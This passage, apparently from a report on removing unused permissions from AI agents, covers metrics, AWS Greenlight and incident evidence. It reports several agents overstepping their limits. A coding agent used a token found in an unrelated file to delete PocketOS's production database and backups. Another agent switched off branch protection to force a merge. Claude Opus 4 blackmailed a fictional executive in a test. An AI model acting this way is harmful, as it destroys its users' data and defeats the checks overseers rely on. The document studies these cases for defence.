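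- **Age of an open finding:** today's date minus the date the finding first appeared
- **Restoration rate:** permissions restored within a year of removal / permissions removed
- **Denials per task:** refused requests / tasks attempted

The unused share is the most popular kind of figure, and it can reward the wrong decision. With complete records, the refund agent gives these results:

| State of the role | Granted | Unused | Unused share |
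|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| After removing the 12 leftovers | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| After removing `Scan` as well | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| After removing everything unused, instead | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| No removals, but a test uses every permission | 24 | 0 | 0% |

The role that fits the job exactly scores 27%, slightly worse than the role with an unnecessary right to scan the table. Two roles get perfect scores, but one doesn't let the agent reverse a refund and the other still lets it delete the orders table.

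Splitting the role can also improve the score without reducing what the agent can do. If the shop moves the 12 leftovers into a second role that the agent is allowed to take on, the main role's unused share falls to 25%. The score also depends on which actions are counted. If the shop included 19 plumbing actions that the agent uses every day, the original share would drop from 63% to 35%. The score doesn't account for resources, so widening a rule from one table to every table doesn't change it.

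The unused share is still useful for finding roles to examine, but it makes a poor target. For the refund agent, a list of the remaining dangerous permissions would be a better target.

The age of open findings shows whether anyone is acting on them. The shop should track the oldest finding as well as the average age, because one finding that is 200 days old and nine that are 5 days old average only about 25 days. It should also date each permission from when it first appeared in a finding, because Security Hub opens a new finding after each partial removal. Otherwise, removing one harmless permission would make the other 14 look new.

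If the shop removed all 15 unused permissions and later had to restore three, its restoration rate would be 20%. The rate takes time to become meaningful. A permission needed about once a year may well not be needed in the first 90 days, so the rate can stay at zero even after a mistaken removal. A zero rate can also mean that the team removes only trivial permissions, or that the agent is failing unnoticed.

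The number of denials per task can be misleadingly high or low. An agent that keeps retrying a refused call adds more denials than one that makes up an answer instead. The count rises when the role successfully blocks a call prompted by a planted instruction, and falls when someone carelessly grants `s3:*`. It omits refused data actions, such as `DeleteItem`, unless the shop has turned on data-event logging. The count is most useful when it is broken down by permission and someone reads the conversations behind any sudden rise.

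### What automated reasoning and Greenlight can prove

Automated reasoning can prove that a new policy adds no access, or that it doesn't allow a particular action, such as deleting the orders table. AWS also uses it to check whether storage buckets are open to the internet (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). But a proof about a policy can't show that the agent needs what the policy allows, because the policy doesn't describe the agent's job.

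AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, applies the technique to an agent's tool calls. According to Pogorelec, Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations until a team approves them. A language model drafts rules from material the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

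Approved rules run in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both are outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit the rules. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that AWS's AgentCore Policy and a toolkit Microsoft released in April already enforce rules outside the agent.

Dickson identifies three things that Greenlight adds: it examines every order in which the agent could call its tools, its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and it looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. A rule that depends on earlier steps could forbid the refund agent from emailing a stranger after reading customer records. An ordinary IAM policy judges each request separately, so it can allow the agent to read those records and to send email, but it can't easily forbid that sequence.

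AWS makes strong claims for the result. Its director of AgentCore, Preethi C N, promised "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent" in an interview for *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's argument that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any. This describes a proof poorly, because a proof covers all scenarios at once, but only those the mathematical model includes.

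*AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) describes an airline that makes 100,000 rebookings a day, where mistakes in 1% of them could strand 1,000 people. Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it held. But Dickson, citing AWS's documentation, notes that Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately. If the booking tool reported a seat that the airline had already given away, the passenger would be stranded even though the proof was valid.

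The documentation describes other limits. A rule that covers one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, and some checks are inconclusive. The permission check applies only to the runtime and gateway that the customer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different gateway. The refund agent's most obvious way to bypass the gateway is the tool that runs short programs. If such a program can obtain the role's credentials and call AWS directly, only the role's permissions limit the request.

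Greenlight can also propose new rules from an agent's recent activity. These proposals have the same weakness as usage records, because a needless scan of the orders table could lead to a rule that permits scanning. People have to approve the proposals, and they should question each one as they would a new permission. Dickson says mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. He recommends running new rules in log-only mode first, giving each a named owner, and keeping a person involved in any irreversible action.

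### The record an auditor needs

An auditor who arrives in a year's time has to be able to test all three claims without relying on anyone's memory. AWS recommends keeping findings with their dates, the action taken on each, and a sign-off for every review. The record should cover the permissions that the shop kept as well as those it removed. By next March, two of the refund agent's entries might look like this:

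| | `DeleteTable` | `StartExecution` |
|---|---|---|
| **Usage evidence** | No recorded attempt since 6 September | No recorded use of Step Functions since 6 September |
| **Other evidence** | Absent from the tools' code | In the code that reverses refunds |
| **Decision** | Remove | Keep for mistaken refunds |
| **Approved by** | Refund team's lead, 8 December | Refund team's lead, 8 December |
| **Change** | Blocked on 9 December; deleted from the policy on 12 March | None |
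| **Check** | Role can no longer delete the table | Test reversal succeeded |

Each entry should also identify the agent's model, prompt and tools at the time, and the policy versions before and after the change. Without those details, the auditor can't tell whether the evidence concerns the agent that is running now.

The shop has to save the usage evidence when it makes the decision. If the agent reverses a refund in February, the new last-accessed date replaces the old one, and the auditor can no longer confirm from AWS that the permission was unused in December.

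To confirm that no removed permission has returned, the auditor needs the full history of changes to the policy, along with each alert and the explanation given for it. Copies of the policy from each quarterly review would miss a permission that someone restored and removed again between reviews. AWS suggests CloudTrail Lake for keeping activity logs long-term and S3 for storing review reports. Neither the agent nor the people who edit its role should be able to alter these logs and reports.

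On 1 December, AWS announced AWS Assurance, a service meant to help with compliance audits of agents, but KBY Technologies found few details of how it works. An auditor can already test an organization's existing records by picking a past date, rebuilding the role's permissions from the stored policies, and asking to see the approval for each permission.

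## How much harm does removing unused permissions prevent?

Once the refund agent's role no longer allows `DeleteTable`, the agent can't delete the orders table through that role, whatever leads the model to try. Written instructions give weaker protection. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes a deliberately artificial test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules to its instructions cut the rate only to 37%.

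The amount of harm that removing unused permissions prevents depends on how often agents would otherwise do damage through them. There is little evidence on how often this happens, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products.

### Other routes to the same damage

An agent can often cause the same damage in several ways. Removing a set of permissions prevents the damage only if every route depends on at least one of them. Suppose the shop removes the refund agent's 12 leftover permissions to protect the contents of its orders table:

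| Route | What it requires | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the table | `DeleteTable` | Yes |
| Delete the orders one by one or in batches | `DeleteItem` or `BatchWriteItem` | Yes |
| Replace each order with an empty one | `PutItem` | Yes |
| Erase the details inside each order | `UpdateItem` | No, because the agent needs it to record refunds |
| Use someone else's credentials | A password or key that the agent can find | No |

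### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its database through the last of these routes. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request.

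PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains, and Crane says the company didn't know the token could also delete volumes. That permission was therefore almost certainly unused, although neither side has published a log of the token's requests.

The cloud providers' access analysers don't examine Railway tokens, so they would not have flagged this one. PocketOS could have made the comparison itself, but only if it had known what the token allowed. Removing permissions that the company had deliberately given Cursor would not have helped either, because the agent used a credential meant for something else.

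Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

Crane seems to be wrong about environments but has a point about operations. Apart from a sign-in system for outside apps, the limits Railway lists restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. A staging-only token would have protected the production database. But PocketOS presumably managed its domains in production, and a token for that environment might still have been able to delete volumes there.

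Railway eventually recovered the data. It also made volume deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were (Railway, 2026). That change would have contained the damage without removing anyone's permissions.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

The facts of the second case are less certain. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS tool that shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one region. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

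Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and denies that a second incident described by the newspaper's sources affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer involved "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the two accounts are compatible. If Kiro deleted the environment under the engineer's role, removing the role's permission to delete it would have prevented the deletion, whoever was at fault.

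Access analysis might not have caught the problem. Neither account identifies the permission or gives the date of its last use, and engineers might have been using it every week to rebuild test environments.

Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access. Review can stop a bad change even when the role needs the permission that allows it, which removing unused permissions can't do, but only if the reviewer notices the mistake.

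### Surveys of agents exceeding their scope

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The 65% includes 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught a near miss, so more than half of the reports involved no material harm.

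The wording also makes the figure hard to interpret. According to TechInformed, respondents reported whether an agent had acted "outside its intended scope or authorized access". This could include at least three different events:

- The agent used a permission that its job didn't require. Removing the permission would have prevented this.
- The agent used a permission it needed, but for the wrong purpose. Removal would have stopped its proper work too.
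- The agent found another credential, as at PocketOS. Trimming its own role would have made no difference.

Other surveys also don't show whether the permissions involved had been unused beforehand. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their "intended permissions", but an agent can go beyond what its owner intended while staying within what its role allows. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Zorz reported in October, about a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares said an agent had reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an action nobody had approved.

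The Cequence survey found that about 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or formally ended, and that many of them still had their credentials and production access. Removing that access is unlikely to break anything, because abandoned agents have no work to interrupt.

### Incident rates and breadth of access

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 205 security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76% had incidents, compared with 17% of those that limited their systems to the access they needed. Teleport, which sells tools for controlling access, states in a press release (2026) that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate.

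The incidents appear to include suspected ones. Across the whole sample, 35% had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, which makes 59%. Separately, 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If those 70% are the over-privileged group, the expected overall rate is

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

which almost matches the 59%. On this reading, "over-privileged" means having more access than a person would, which isn't the same as having more than the job requires. The comparison group would contain about 60 organisations, of which about 10 had an incident or suspected one.

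The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that broad access caused the incidents. Companies that use AI heavily tend to give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose access has no effect, and 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users have an incident. If heavy users make up 94% of the over-privileged group and 10% of the other group, the two groups' incident rates would be 76% and 17%.

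Such a lopsided split is unlikely, so broad access may well explain part of the gap. But other results in the survey show that these comparisons can be misleading. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, but making companies less confident is not a plausible way to prevent incidents. Rates also varied by industry, from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, and Teleport suggests that the industries with high rates are further along in adopting AI.

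Incidents could also be the reason companies report overly broad permissions. A company that has just had an incident investigates its agents' permissions and discovers that they were too broad, while one that hasn't may never check. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege.

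A company with many agents could run a better test by removing unused permissions from a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the damage in the two halves. Serious incidents are rare, so the test might need hundreds of agents or several years. An easier approach would be to look up when the agents in past incidents had last used the permissions involved.

### Harm through permissions in daily use

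A strong reason to expect removal to prevent little harm is that agents can do plenty of damage with permissions they use every day. Pluto Security, which monitors companies' AI use, examined 74,037 findings that it had rated medium risk or higher in September and October 2026. According to Zorz, 55% were tool misuse, in which an agent put data or systems at risk by using tools it had legitimately received. Fewer than 1% involved prompt injection that hijacked the agent's goal.

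These findings are automated risk ratings, so they don't show how often anyone suffered harm. An agent can also have "legitimately received" a permission it didn't need. In one of Pluto's cases, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change, but the project's protection rules blocked it. The agent switched off the protection, merged the change and switched the protection back on. Its job didn't include switching off the protection, so a narrower role would have stopped it. Removing excess permissions could therefore prevent some of the harm in the 55%.

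Access analysis might still miss that permission, because this one use would take it off the unused list.

With the invented figures used earlier to rank removals, the refund agent's unused rights to delete the orders table, delete single orders and create queues carry an expected loss of about $2,500 a year. Suppose the agent also pays a wrong refund of $40 in one of every 1,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, that costs $14,600 a year. Removing the three unused rights would prevent only about 15% of the combined loss. The shop would save more by requiring approval for unusual refunds.

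### Harmless permissions that combine

Permissions can also become dangerous in combination, even when different agents hold them. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such combinations. The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart, and defines the distance between two different resources as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. Two resources in the same team are closer together than two in different divisions. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity.

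The company then sets two limits. The first, τ, is the greatest distance allowed between any two resources that one agent can reach, either directly or through agents it influences. The second, θ, is the distance at which one agent's possible influence over another becomes worth examining. In Parisel's example, τ is 0.5 and θ is 0.21875.

In the example, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to approve it. The requester writes a market-risk report and puts evidence in a review queue. The approver reads that evidence and the deployment policy, then writes its decision to a second queue. Approval gives the requester access to the release.

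The requester's own permissions all lie within the finance department, at depth 2. With F = 1.75, their greatest distance is 1.75 × 2^−5, or about 0.055. The approver's permissions span finance and engineering, whose lowest shared branch is at depth 1, so their greatest distance is 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875. Both agents are well under the limit of 0.5, even when the calculation includes what each can reach through the other.

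The theory still flags the pair because the requester can write to a queue that the approver reads, and the distance between the market-risk report and the deployment policy is 0.21875, which meets θ. The requester can therefore influence the decision that controls its own access, which Parisel calls decision manipulation.

If both agents do their jobs every day, they use all of these permissions, so access analysis flags none of them. Removing the requester's right to submit evidence would stop the manipulation but also break the approval process. The company could instead have a person make the decision, or have a third agent gather the evidence independently.

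Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements worth reviewing, and a flag doesn't show that the agents have done anything wrong. The result also depends on the chosen limits. If the company raised θ to 0.25, the method would no longer flag this pair. The distance also doesn't account for what an action does, so the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero.

### What a smaller role still limits

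A smaller role can slow down damage that it doesn't prevent. Suppose the orders table holds 200,000 orders. With `DeleteTable`, the agent could delete the whole table in one request. With only `UpdateItem`, it would have to erase each order's details separately. At 50 orders a second, that would take 67 minutes, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The extra time gives an alarm on unusual activity a chance to work.

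This also changes how to read the 15% in the refund example. The shop loses $40 on each wrong refund and can absorb these losses while it looks for the cause. Losing the orders table would cost $200,000 at once, which a small shop might not survive. An average gives both kinds of loss the same weight, although the shop has much more reason to fear the second.

Removing a permission from one agent can also reduce the risk from other agents. In Parisel's theory, an agent's reach includes the permissions of every agent it can influence. If the stock agent can message the refund agent, removing `DeleteTable` from the refund agent also stops anyone who takes over the stock agent from using that permission, unless the stock agent has another route to it. Issuing credentials for a single task can limit an agent's reach further.

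The shop could instead keep an unused permission and require a person to approve each attempt to use it. An experiment suggests that this gives much weaker protection than removing the permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

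One group of users first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent tried to overreach 245 times in this group and succeeded 148 times, and users had approved 133 of those successful actions when prompted. Some users may have been happy with the extra actions, and a security team would probably be stricter. But these users supervised one simulated day with at most 18 prompts, far fewer than a busy agent could generate.
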